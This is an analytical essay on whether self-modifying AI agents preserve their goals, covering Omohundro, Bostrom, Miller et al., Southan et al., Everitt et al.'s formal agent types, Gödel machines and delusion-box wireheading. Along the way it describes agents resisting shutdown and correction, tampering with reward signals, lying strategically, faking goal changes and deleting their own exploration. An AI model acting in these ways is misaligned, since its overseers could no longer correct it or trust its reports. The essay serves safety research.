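He reasons that the system will expect later versions of itself to make modifications too. For those modifications to serve its present goals, the later versions must know what the goals are, so the system has a reason to work them out and record them clearly. It will probably find that it has several and that they conflict. A robot that values both chess and checkers has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and a utility function settles this by putting both on a single scale.

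In his talk, Omohundro presented the expected utility theorem as showing that a rational agent must act as if it maximises expected utility, for some utility function and some set of probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Otherwise, he said, other agents can exploit it, so that it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. This claim is stronger than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which takes the probabilities as given and concerns only the form of an agent's preferences.

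His example is a traveller who prefers New York to Chicago, Memphis to New York, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Chicago, the traveller pays to go to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago. If each trip costs $100, the traveller ends up where they started with $300 less and the same reasons to set off again, so someone who noticed could keep making money by selling them tickets.

Competitors in business and in evolution exploit only the irrationalities they have already found. Omohundro thinks a self-improving AI would look for all its weaknesses, including those nobody has exploited yet, and remove them where doing so didn't take too many resources. As a result, systems of many different designs would come to resemble utility maximisers.

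The traveller's circular preferences are a defect, but the theorem doesn't determine how to repair them. Dropping any one of the three preferences gives a consistent ranking, but the top city could be Memphis, New York or Chicago, depending on which is dropped. Dropping the preference for Chicago over Memphis, for example, puts Memphis first. A system with muddled preferences may therefore have no existing utility function to discover. It has to settle some of its preferences for the first time, and the goals it later protects will depend on how it settles them.

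The pressure towards consistency may also be weaker than Omohundro suggests. Bostrom notes that an agent with inconsistent probabilities loses little if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or if it refuses to bet, and it saves the effort of making them consistent. The same is true of preferences, since the traveller loses nothing by staying in Chicago. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent should store its utility function explicitly. The only reason to do so is to guide later modifications.

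A LessWrong discussion, *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, raises a more basic objection. Suppose researchers with only a shallow understanding build a program that happens to make intelligent decisions. Observers can describe it as pursuing goals, but it has no evident reason to stabilise them. People talk about finding out what they really want because they have the concept of a goal, and the program may have nothing similar. With more computing power, it might keep acting haphazardly on a larger scale. One participant complained that Omohundro and Yudkowsky had assumed a system built to pursue goals consistently and then concluded that it would do so. Another pointed out that chess programs already have a simple goal and play better than any human, yet would never behave like Omohundro's robot, even with infinite computing power.

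Chess programs don't behave that way, because they search through board positions. No position represents the program's own code or its power switch, so the search never covers changes to either. A participant who defended Omohundro replied that a general AI with the goal of playing chess would have a wider view of the world and could consider such changes. That is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend on how the AI is built, whereas Omohundro claims in his paper's abstract that the drives will appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design".

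Another defence in the same discussion starts from the meaning of the word "agent". Calling something an agent means expecting its goals to shape the future, and its own later design is a part of the future it can easily control. If it let its successor pursue something else, it would not have been an agent with the original goals. This holds even if the goals aren't written down anywhere. But the defence makes goal-keeping part of the definition of an agent, so it gives no way to predict which programs will turn out to be agents.

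In his talk, Omohundro adds the condition that the system must be able to predict, at least roughly, what its actions will lead to, and must use those predictions when it chooses. Suppose a program chooses by comparing predicted futures, using a procedure so tangled that nobody could say what its goal is. If it can predict the effects of an edit to itself, it can apply the same procedure to the edit and reject it if the resulting future ranks low. It doesn't need an explicit goal to do this. The argument can therefore apply to a system with implicit goals, but not to one that doesn't evaluate the consequences of changing itself, such as a program that acts on fixed responses or looks ahead only within a chess game. Whether real minds contain anything distinct enough to call a final goal is a separate dispute.

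### The exceptions that its proponents accept

Omohundro and Bostrom both say that agents will sometimes change their own final goals. In Omohundro's account, these cases all arise because an agent's utility function is a physical thing that takes up space and that others may be able to see.

An agent could have a final goal about its own stored utility function. Omohundro imagines an agent whose utility is the total time that its stored function has the value zero, so it does best by overwriting that function. He calls this obscure and doubts that anyone would want to build it. Bostrom gives a more familiar example, an agent whose final goal is to become motivated by compassion. It would have to acquire a new final goal to achieve the one it has.

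Deleting part of a utility function may also serve an agent's goals if that part takes up a lot of memory and the agent expects never to use it. The chess robot might have a long section on how to value games under medieval rules that nobody plays any more. Deleting that section would almost certainly leave the robot's choices unchanged, so this exception allows the written function to change but hardly affects behaviour.

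One exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is that an agent can sometimes deter an attack by making itself value revenge. Suppose an attack would reduce the chess robot's total wins by 1,000, and retaliating would reduce them by another 200. Once attacked, the robot won't retaliate, because that would only add to its loss. The attacker knows this, so it attacks. If the robot adds a term to its utility function that values revenge, and lets the attacker see it, the attacker may stay away. If the attacker attacks anyway, the robot loses 1,200 wins instead of 1,000. By the robot's original chess function, adding the term is worthwhile as long as the chance of being attacked anyway is below five in six.

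Others can also force or pay a system to change its goals. In Omohundro's 2013 examples, a very poor system might accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals. A defeated military system would prefer a modification that kept some of its original goals over complete destruction, and a criminal one might accept law-abiding terms in its utility function to stay out of prison. The chess robot might agree to play checkers. If its owner will otherwise unplug it with probability p, it can expect 9,000 × (1 − p) chess wins if it refuses and 4,500 if it agrees, so it should agree when p is more than one half.

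In all these cases the agent still judges the change by its present goals, but the premise that a successor with different goals would do less for them is false. The exceptions therefore support the reasoning behind goal preservation but limit its conclusion. They also mean that an AI's likely behaviour depends on which other agents are present.

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that when an agent finds its picture of the world was wrong, it may have to restate its goals in terms of a better one. This could count as translating the old goal or as adopting a new one. The argument is little help in choosing between translations, because the agent's present goal uses concepts that the agent has just given up.

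### Bargaining, blackmail and alliances

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) think that changes of this sort could be common. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* gives three conditions under which an AI would usually want to change its utility function. The AI must expect the change to lead to better results by its old function, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its utility function at least in part.

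When nobody can look inside an agent, it usually has no need to change its utility function, because it can get the same benefit by acting as if it had the new one. Miller and colleagues describe a case where this doesn't work. A villain has a scanner that reads utility functions and threatens to shoot anyone with the wrong one, so acting differently would not protect the agent.

An agent can benefit from changing its utility function when it needs others to trust its promises. Suppose an AI offers Alice a reward for cooperating. Once she has cooperated, the AI gains nothing by giving her the reward, so she doesn't expect to get it and doesn't cooperate. If the AI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking its word would greatly reduce its utility, Alice can trust the offer, and both of them gain. A good reputation might also make the offer believable, but an agent that can quickly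 make itself trustworthy has less to lose from a bad reputation, so people will rely on its reputation less.

Complete honesty might be a mistake. Suppose an AI is defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker doesn't know which. If the attacker knows that the AI sometimes lies, it ignores what the AI says and plays safe by raiding the fields. If the AI can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak and destroy it. If a raid causes a loss of 10 and destruction a loss of 100, the known liar always loses 10, while the honest AI loses an average of 50.

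Negotiation and blackmail give an agent further motives to change its goals. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to accept less than $80 will probably get $80. If both are like this, they get nothing. An AI that would hate to give in to blackmail is a poor target for it. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could make itself loathe green paperclips, so that enemies trying to hurt it would make green paperclips and serve its original goal.

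Miller and colleagues argue that how much an AI would change its goals depends on its surroundings. An AI far more powerful than everything else around it doesn't need to care how others treat it and will probably leave its goals alone. One that faces a few powerful rivals will make some changes. An AI among many equals, where falling slightly behind means destruction, might give up almost all of its original utility function for one that helps it survive. Miller and colleagues present this as a challenge to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They argue that in some environments, greater intelligence would lead an AI to adopt particular goals.

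Their argument rests on small imagined games, which show that an agent could gain by changing its goals but not how often it would. Making such a change observable to others is also harder than it is in the games. An AI gains most if others wrongly believe that its goals have changed, so they have reason to doubt any change it announces. It might have hidden a virus that will later restore its old utility function. An AI that has sincerely changed might have to search its own code for a virus left by its past self. These problems reduce the benefit of changing. In Yudkowsky's forecast, the AI pulls far ahead of everyone else in days or a couple of years, and soon has no rivals whose trust it needs.

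Their strongest example against goal stability is an alliance between a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser. To make the alliance trustworthy, each adopts a utility function that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Suppose war would leave the universe with 10 billion of each, while surrender would leave it with 50 billion thumbtacks and no paperclips.

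| Utility function | War | Surrender |
|---|---|---|
| Original: paperclips only | 10 | 0 |
| After the alliance: half paperclips, half thumbtacks | 10 | 25 |

The former paperclip maximiser surrenders and ends up hating paperclips. It approved both changes by the goals it had at the time, but its original goal would have ruled out the second. An agent that judges every change by its current goals can therefore still lose its original goals over a series of changes, because after the first change it is judging by a different goal.

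An AI could guard against this by building into its new function, from the start, a ban on any change that would be worse by its original function. But its allies want its new concern for thumbtacks to be secure even if that means fewer paperclips, so the more firmly it protects its original goal, the less they would trust it and the less it could gain by taking on a second goal.

### The timing problem

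Miller and colleagues accept that a rational agent judges changes by its present goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish "means-rationality", adopting suitable means to one's ends, from "ends-rationality", choosing ends for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality much as they define means-rationality. The convergence thesis has to rely on means-rationality alone, because its proponents apply it to any final goal, including goals nobody could have a good reason to choose.

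Southan and colleagues give the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents her with it. On Monday night she decides to give up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. On Monday, when she still had the goal, there was no cake to eat. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never failed to take the means to a goal she had at the time, and that the same is true of any agent that drops a goal. If they are right, even Gandhi could take the pill without failing in means-rationality. He might still have moral reasons to refuse, but the convergence thesis can't rely on those, because it doesn't assume that there are moral truths for an AI to recognise.

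Some philosophers already understand the requirement in a way that makes this conclusion easier to accept. *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason* (Way, 2010) defends a version of the view that a person must either intend the necessary means to an end or not intend the end. On this view, someone who intends to run a marathon but won't train is at fault for the combination, and could fix it either by training or by giving up the marathon.

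The main reply is that the agent goes wrong earlier, when it decides to drop the goal. Critics illustrate this by adapting one of the paper's own examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a certain button on the first day, but she doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer wants to paint the wall, so leaving it unpainted is not a failure. Her failure was on the first day, when she still wanted the wall to be blue but didn't take a step she knew was necessary for it.

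Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply and call it the "delay objection". They agree that it is normally irrational to let oneself lose a means one will need, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because an agent that has lost a goal no longer has that goal to fail at. The critics answer that the irrationality they object to occurs on the first day, before any painting is due, just as Marian would have been irrational that day if she had let the only paint shop close without buying paint. An exception for goals needs a reason to treat losing the goal differently from losing the chance to buy paint, since the wall stays unpainted in both cases.

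The disagreement depends on what it means to have a goal. If Marian's goal is a blue wall, her plans should take account of everything that affects whether the wall gets painted, including what she will want tomorrow. If her aim is only never to fail at a goal she still has, giving up the goal is as good as painting the wall. The chess robot has the first kind of goal. Its utility function counts chess wins whenever they occur, so it ranks 4,500 wins below 9,000 even if the robot will have stopped caring about winning.

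Another objection is that a goal is hardly a goal if it gives an agent no reason to resist losing it. If a system has mechanisms that favour whatever is likely to bring about a blue wall, those mechanisms will also count against abandoning that goal. In discussing the paper, Southan has defended a broader definition, on which a final goal is any end that an agent intends to bring about for its own sake. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would be like, and it might not care about its goals in the way people care about theirs. This is a fair point about the range of possible minds, but Omohundro's argument concerns systems that maximise expected utility, which do have the mechanisms the objection describes.

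The timing problem doesn't depend on the agent being short-sighted, although some readers thought it did. Ronya can foresee the cake on Tuesday, and Southan and colleagues still find nothing irrational in her decision. Short-sighted agents do behave differently. An AI that considers only its next step has no reason to prefer either of two actions that each produce ten paperclips now, even if one also replaces its goal with making cakes. An AI that looked two steps ahead would normally keep its goal, because it could see that a cake maker would produce no paperclips in the second step.

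They also don't dispute that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, nor do they predict that AIs will abandon their goals. Their conclusion is therefore weaker than their abstract suggests. In the abstract, they reject the claim that a rational agent "will tend to preserve its goals" because doing so makes it better at achieving them. Showing that an agent may drop its goals without being irrational doesn't refute that claim, because agents can be expected to do many useful things that rationality doesn't require.

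### A prediction about one kind of agent

Even if the timing problem is real, most of the original argument still holds as a prediction. An agent will usually protect its final goals if it looks ahead, considers how its future goals will affect what happens, and ranks the results by its current goals. Everitt and colleagues prove a version of this for idealised agents. An agent that instead ranked each future by the goals it would have at that point would have reason to adopt the easiest goal it could find, and assuming that an AI will be rational doesn't tell us which kind of agent it will be.

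People often state the prediction without its conditions. For example, *Problems with Robin Hanson's Quillette Article On AI* objects to Hanson's portrayal of an AI that might suddenly change its priorities and become murderous. It argues that an AI in control of its own values will not change them and will stop others from doing so, and it quotes LessWrong's wiki to show that this reasoning is standard. The argument is good if the AI fits the description above and has nothing to gain from bargaining, but it doesn't cover the time before the AI gains control of its values, when Yudkowsky expected them to drift.

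There are reasons to expect AIs of this kind. People seem to be roughly like this about what they care about most, and developers who want an AI to carry out long projects have reason to build one that keeps working towards the same result. But these reasons apply only to AIs that resemble people or that developers train for such work. Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would also hold for a superintelligence unlike anything that exists now.

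An agent of the right kind may also have several final goals, and its choice depends on all of them together. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that even if survival helps an agent with one of its goals, it may not serve its goals as a whole, because these might include respect for what people want. He concludes that the argument for self-preservation needs further assumptions about which goals an agent has and how much weight each carries. The argument for goal preservation needs them too. If the chess robot also valued its owner's wishes, and its owner's satisfaction mattered more to it than 4,500 wins, it would agree to learn checkers. It would still be judging the change by its present goals, and for the same reason it might resist an attempt to make it stop caring what its owner wants.

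## Proofs about agents that can rewrite their own goals

The chess agent that found a bug in its text interface can use the bug to replace its goal of winning with a function that always returns 1. Omohundro's argument implies that it should not, because an agent that no longer cared about winning would win less. Everitt and colleagues formalized this argument and found that it holds for one of the three kinds of agent they defined. These agents differ in which utility function they use to evaluate the future and in whose decisions they expect to shape it.

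### A model in which every action can change the agent

The model starts from a standard agent that cannot modify itself. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, the input from its sensors. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. The agent has a policy π, which picks an action for every possible history, and a belief ρ, which gives the probability of each percept after each action. Its utility function u gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent discounts later scores, multiplying the score one step ahead by a discount factor γ, the score two steps ahead by γ², and so on. With γ at 0.9, a score ten steps ahead is reduced to about 35 per cent of its original value, and the total for any future is at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

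In the self-modifying version, an action also includes the choice of the agent's next utility function or policy:

action at step t = (world action, uₜ₊₁) or (world action, πₜ₊₁)

When the agent picks a utility function, it follows the best policy for that function from the next step on. When it picks a policy, it names the policy, for instance by giving the text of a program. It cannot choose from all conceivable policies, because a policy must specify which policy to pick after each history, and there are always more such policies than names for them.

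In this model the agent can install any available function or policy at any moment, without penalty. No real machine would have this freedom, but assuming it makes a negative result stronger. If an agent declines to rewrite its goal when it could do so at every step, it has no new reason to try when it has fewer opportunities.

Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its "performance", its expected total discounted utility given all the changes it will make to itself. They measure this with the agent's initial utility function, which they assume captures what the designers wanted.

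### Three rules for valuing the future

An agent that can change itself needs a rule for comparing futures in which it has different goals. Everitt and colleagues define three such rules. In the formulas, hₖ is the history up to step k, uₜ is the agent's utility function at the moment of decision, and the sum runs over the present step and all later ones.

| Agent | Value of a plan at step t | Whose decisions it expects |
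|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ) ] | Its present policy's, at every later step |
| Ignorant | E[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) ] | Its present policy's, at every later step |
| Realistic | E[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) ] | Those of whatever policy will be in force by then |

The hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have just after choosing that step's action. It therefore favors outcomes that its later selves will score highly by whatever utility functions they then have.

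The ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, as Omohundro's argument requires, but it predicts that future as if its present policy would always choose its actions. Designers could easily build one by accident. Most theory treats the agent and its environment as separate, so an agent built on that theory cannot represent an action that changes the agent itself. A better model of the world would not necessarily fix this. A robot might have an accurate model of its own computer, including the file that stores its goal, and still rank its plans as if its policy would never change.

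The realistic agent also uses its present function, but it predicts what its modified self would actually do.

### The chess agent's decision

Suppose the chess agent earns an average of 0.6 a step as long as it cares about winning. With "always 1" installed, it would have no reason to play well and would earn 0.1. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent can make its next move and issue the command in the same step.

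| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| Ignorant | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Realistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal because the new utility function will assign maximum utility to every later step. The ignorant agent sees no difference between replacing its goal and keeping it, because it expects to keep playing equally well either way. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it foresees that changing it would lead to one more good move and then a long run of careless ones.

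Any of the three agents would get 1.5 after the swap, measured by the original utility function, but only the realistic agent predicts this correctly. It prefers to keep its goal whenever the modified agent would play worse and it gives the future any weight, so its decision doesn't depend on the exact numbers. With a more short-sighted discount factor of 0.5, for example, it would value keeping the goal at 1.2 and replacing it at 0.7.

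The ignorant agent's tie is easier to break. If typing the command used up a turn, the agent would lose 0.6 now and expect to play normally afterwards, so it would value the swap at 5.4 and leave its goal alone. If the command also gave it something slightly useful, such as extra time for the next move, it would make the swap. Neither decision depends on what the command does to the agent's goal.

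All three agents are equally able to rewrite their goals, and they face the same bug. They differ only in the rule they use to value the future, and that rule determines whether they keep their original goals.

### Why the results hold in general

Theorem 14 in the paper covers the hedonistic agent. No step can score above 1, so no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). Installing the goal "always 1" reaches that maximum whatever the agent then does in the world, so it is an optimal plan for every hedonistic agent, regardless of its original goal. Even a hedonistic agent that correctly predicted its later behaviour would make the same change, because its later self would still give that behaviour the maximum score.

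It is less certain what such an agent would do next. In the worst case Everitt and colleagues describe, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and people might find it very hard to stop. They compare it to a computer virus, a very simple program that can already be hard to get rid of. In a milder case, the agent doesn't mind being shut down. The function "always 1" assigns every future the same value, so the agent would resist shutdown only if it counted the time after shutdown as worth less than 1.

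Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent assigns the same value to any two policies that differ only in the modification they make at one step. It predicts the same actions and percepts under both and scores them with the same function. An ignorant agent can therefore be optimal by its own rule whether or not it modifies itself at any given step. It might install a policy that wrecks its own circuits, because doing so would not lower the value it calculates.

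For the realistic agent, Theorem 16 shows that if the first policy is optimal, then on every history h that the agent's own choices lead to,

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Here Q₁ is the realistic value of an action, measured by the agent's original utility function. The action the agent takes at step t is exactly as good by that function as the one its first policy would have taken, no matter how many changes the agent has made by then.

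The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent has played optimally so far and is considering a successor that would blunder in reply to one particular move by its opponent. The agent assigns every percept, including that move, a nonzero probability, so it values the successor slightly less than its present self. Choosing that successor would therefore not be optimal. Any successor the agent chooses must also play optimally, and the same reasoning applies to the successor's own choice.

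Everitt and colleagues remark that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because its value function is the definition of performance. They also prove that no chain of optimal choices can lead the agent away from its original goal, even though each version of the agent chooses its successor. The agent's utility function needs no penalty for self-modification. Such a penalty would be hard to write, because it would have to cover every harmful change but exempt useful ones, such as a rewrite that makes the program faster.

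The theorem applies to the agent's behavior, so the text of its goal can still change. A realistic chess agent could replace its utility function with one that halves every score, because it would still play the same way. It could also adopt a successor that plays hopelessly in positions it expects never to reach. For example, an agent that would never sacrifice its queen on the third move loses nothing by choosing a successor that plays badly after that sacrifice. If a hardware fault then caused the sacrifice, the successor would play the rest of the game badly.

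### Hibbard's earlier proof and the problem of ties

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) reached a similar conclusion earlier, with a shorter proof. Its agent also chooses an action and a next policy together, and it values policies by a rule equivalent to the realistic one. Proposition 4 shows that this agent always chooses to keep its current policy. If another policy were strictly better at some point, it would also be strictly better after at least one possible next observation. But the agent's current policy already picks the best option available at that point, so no other policy can be better.

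The proof depends heavily on its rule for ties. Hibbard assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, and asks, "why go to the effort to self-modify for no improvement?" Everitt and colleagues point out that the proposition shows only that some optimal policy does not modify itself. Other policies could be equally optimal and modify themselves constantly. Hibbard's statement holds even for ignorant agents. The ignorant chess agent rates keeping and swapping its goal equally, at 6 each, so under Hibbard's rule it would keep its goal without having noticed the danger.

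In the 2016 theorem, the agent may break ties arbitrarily. This matters for safety because designers want assurance that nothing will go wrong, and the existence of one safe policy does not guarantee that the agent will follow it.

Hibbard noticed that his proof seemed to imply, absurdly, that an agent should refuse to replace its beliefs with more accurate ones. If it judges every change by using its present beliefs to predict the results, it should reject new beliefs for the same reason that it rejects a new goal. He answers that an agent evaluates its beliefs by comparing them with its past observations, and that the model includes this correction as ordinary learning. Goals can't be checked against observations in this way. The proof therefore assumes the separation between beliefs and goals on which the maximiser model depends, and a system that stored both in the same place would need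 a different argument.

### What the assumptions leave out

The theorem about realistic agents depends on several conditions, some of which exclude the cases where Omohundro, Bostrom, and Miller and colleagues expected an agent to change its goals.

| Assumption | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The agent knows how each change will affect its later behaviour | Edits with unforeseen effects, and successors too complex for the agent to predict |
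| Beliefs do not depend on modifications, so the agent expects the same percepts whatever it does to itself | Other agents who can read its goals and respond to them |
| Utility does not depend on modifications | Goals about the agent's own goals, such as the goal of becoming compassionate |
| The first policy is already optimal | Agents that need to improve themselves |
| The guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own choices lead to | What happens after a fault or an outsider forces a different action |
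| Only the agent changes itself | Edits by its makers or by an attacker |

Everitt and colleagues say they would most like to relax the first condition, by letting the agent learn what its modifications do.

The condition on beliefs excludes bargains and threats, which provide most of the reasons for an agent to change its goals. For example, a desire for revenge deters an attacker only if the attacker can see it, but in the 2016 model nothing outside the agent can react to how the agent has changed itself.

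Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, had already studied an environment that can read the agent's code. They posed the Simpleton Gambit, which LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes as an offer of extremely high reward if the agent makes itself unable to do anything beyond a default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts the offer if it is genuine.

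The chess agent can face the same situation. Suppose its utility is the reward it receives, and someone who can inspect its code promises a reward of 1 at every later step if it turns itself into a program that always submits the same move. By the realistic rule, accepting is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6 and refusing is worth 6. If the promise is false and the repeated move earns nothing, accepting is worth only 0.6. The agent should accept if it is more than 60 per cent confident that the promise is true.

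Orseau and Ring use a rule for valuing the future that is equivalent to the realistic one, so the different answer comes from the environment. An agent that judges everything by its present goals will keep those goals when nobody can see them, but may give them up if somebody can see them and will reward the change.

Mathematical work on Omohundro's other drives does not fill these gaps. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, show that an agent will tend to seize resources even from parts of the universe it doesn't care about. Their agent has a fixed utility function and no action that could alter it, so its behaviour is no evidence about whether an agent that could change its goal would keep it.

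### The Gödel machine's rule for rewriting itself

The assumption that the first policy is already optimal removes most of the reason for self-improvement, because an optimal agent has nothing to gain from becoming smarter. Nor would it gain from thinking faster, since thinking takes no time in the 2016 model. The Gödel machine is closer to the dangerous AI described in the early texts, because it starts with mediocre software and its computation takes time.

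As Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes it, the initial program has one part that deals with the world and another that searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms describing its hardware, its environment, its own code and its utility function. The searcher writes a candidate replacement program and tries to prove this inequality:

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the present program running)

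If it finds a proof in time, the machine switches.

The right-hand side includes the value of continuing to search, since a machine that keeps its present program may find a better replacement later. A proof that switching now beats waiting therefore also proves that switching beats whatever the searcher would have found later. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", relative to the axioms and the searcher the machine began with. His theorem requires the axioms to be consistent, since an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a ruinous change is an improvement.

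The same rule governs changes to the goal. Before the chess agent could install "always 1", the searcher would have to prove that 1.5 is greater than 6, which it cannot do if its axioms are correct. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed rule, under which the machine switches as soon as it can prove that the change makes things no worse. This allows ties, but they are harmless here because the machine compares what will really happen after each choice.

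The Gödel machine thus keeps its goal for the same reason as the realistic agent, without having to be optimal at the start. However, it must reject any change it cannot prove useful, even one that would be an improvement. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments the machine would never prove any rewrite useful and so would never change its original software. He replies that if no proof exists, people could not do much either. But engineers regularly adopt changes because they did well in tests, without proof that they will continue to do well. A machine that improved itself this way could become more capable much faster, but it would have no guarantee that each change served its goal.

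A Gödel machine can remove even its own requirement for proofs. Schmidhuber imagines an environment in which the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible. The machine might then delete its proof searcher as a waste of time. This decision would be correct by its utility function, but nothing in the machine would check later changes. Proofs about successors also raise a logical difficulty. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) explain in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* that an agent with too much power to reason about itself falls into inconsistency, while one with too little cannot approve obviously good changes.

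### When the goal stays and the task is abandoned

A realistic agent may keep its utility function and still stop playing chess. In the original example, that function returns the reward the interface reports. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem covers changes to the function but not to the signals it receives. If the agent could alter the chess program to report a reward of 1 at every step, it would value doing so at 10 and honest play at 6, so it would take over the program without changing its goal.

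Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this possibility with an imaginary "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's sensors and rewrites observations however the agent chooses. They show that an agent seeking reward will use the box once its confidence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it can earn without the box. For the chess agent, with r at 0.6, this is about 71 per cent. They argue, without a full proof, that agents built to reach a goal defined by their observations, or to predict their observations correctly, would also use the box. They add that a Gödel machine's proof requirement would not stop it from using the box.

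Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constantly using the delusion box. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that an agent can easily fake a reward but not new knowledge, because it already knows anything it would put into the box.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code as well. In a simplified case, the only alternative program repeats one useless action forever. The ideal reward-seeking agent sets the box to give it maximum reward. After that, it can lose reward only if its program is replaced, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. An observer who saw it defending its program might wrongly conclude that it was still devoted to its original task.

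Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw observations. He gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight while he writes: he cares whether they are really content, so a pleasant illusion about them would be no use to him. In one of his test cases, an agent has to predict a signal that takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. If the agent watches the signal, it is certain of three predictions in four and guesses the other, for an average score of 0.875. If it feeds itself false observations, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it has a reason to keep watching the signal.

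Hibbard demonstrates this with two small examples and doesn't claim a general proof. The incentive also disappears in a world so regular that the agent no longer needs to observe it after learning the pattern. Still, his examples show that designers have two separate things to get right: the rule for valuing the future, which determines whether the utility function survives, and what that function refers to, which determines whether its survival benefits anyone.

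### Which training methods resemble which agent

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) makes the most direct attempt to match these agents to real methods. It restates the conditions for goal preservation as three requirements. The agent must have a model of the world and score imagined futures by its current utility function. It must be able to predict how changes to itself will affect its later policy. Finally, its reward function must not favour self-modification.

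Model-free reinforcement learning does not meet the requirement to score imagined futures, because the program learns which actions tend to lead to reward without building a model of the world. Suppose such a program once typed the command that installs "always 1", and training then continued with the new function as its source of reward. The high scores that followed would strengthen its tendency to type the command. The program would end up in the same place as the hedonistic agent, but a hedonistic planner could choose the command in advance, while the learner would first have to type it by chance.

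Q-learning falls short on prediction because it assumes, when it estimates the value of each action, that the program will choose the best action at every later step. Everitt, Lea and Hutter observe that it therefore behaves as if nothing could change its software or policy, which makes it resemble the ignorant agent. Q-learning is usually model-free as well, so a real program may share one fault with the hedonistic agent and another with the ignorant one.

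The requirement about the reward function is most likely to fail when the system learns that function during training. For example, a program that learns its goal from human ratings could come to value changes to itself if its raters had approved of them. The realistic agent most closely resembles a program that plans with a model of the world and a reward function its designers wrote in advance.

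Even that program might not remain as its designers built it. Many learning systems occasionally take random actions so that they don't get stuck with false beliefs about the world. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent might remove the part of itself that produces these actions, because they usually lower its expected score. It would keep its goal but lose its best chance of finding out that its beliefs were wrong. For a similar reason, it would resist its makers' attempts to correct its goal.

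The matching dates from 2018 and concerns programs that learn mainly from reward. Developers of large language models first train them to predict text and then adjust them, often with reinforcement learning. The adjustment algorithm does not plan for the model's future, but the resulting model may be able to reason about changes to itself, and it need not value those changes as one would expect from the algorithm. People also learn partly from pleasure, and many would still refuse a drug that made them happy by destroying their interest in everything they now care about.

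## What happens when an agent cannot fully predict its successor

The realistic agent of the 2016 theorems keeps its goal because it knows exactly what each modified version of itself would do. An agent that improves itself in practice will know less, so it could damage its goal by mistake even while trying to preserve it. If every change carries the same chance p of altering the goal, independently of the others, the chance that the goal survives n changes is

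(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted a goal to last through a billion changes.

| Chance that one change alters the goal | Chance that the goal survives a billion changes |
|---|---|
| One in a million | e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero |
| One in a billion | e⁻¹, about 37% |
| One in 100 billion | e^(−0.01), about 99% |

These figures assume that the risk never falls. If the first change carried a 1 per cent risk and each later change carried half the risk of the one before, the goal would have a 98 per cent chance of surviving, however many changes followed. An agent that rapidly got better at checking its own changes could therefore make a few risky ones early on and still be likely to keep its goal.

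Testing cannot establish risks as low as those in the table. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below one in a billion, engineers would need about three billion independent trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a search program that had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the parts its designers thought relevant.

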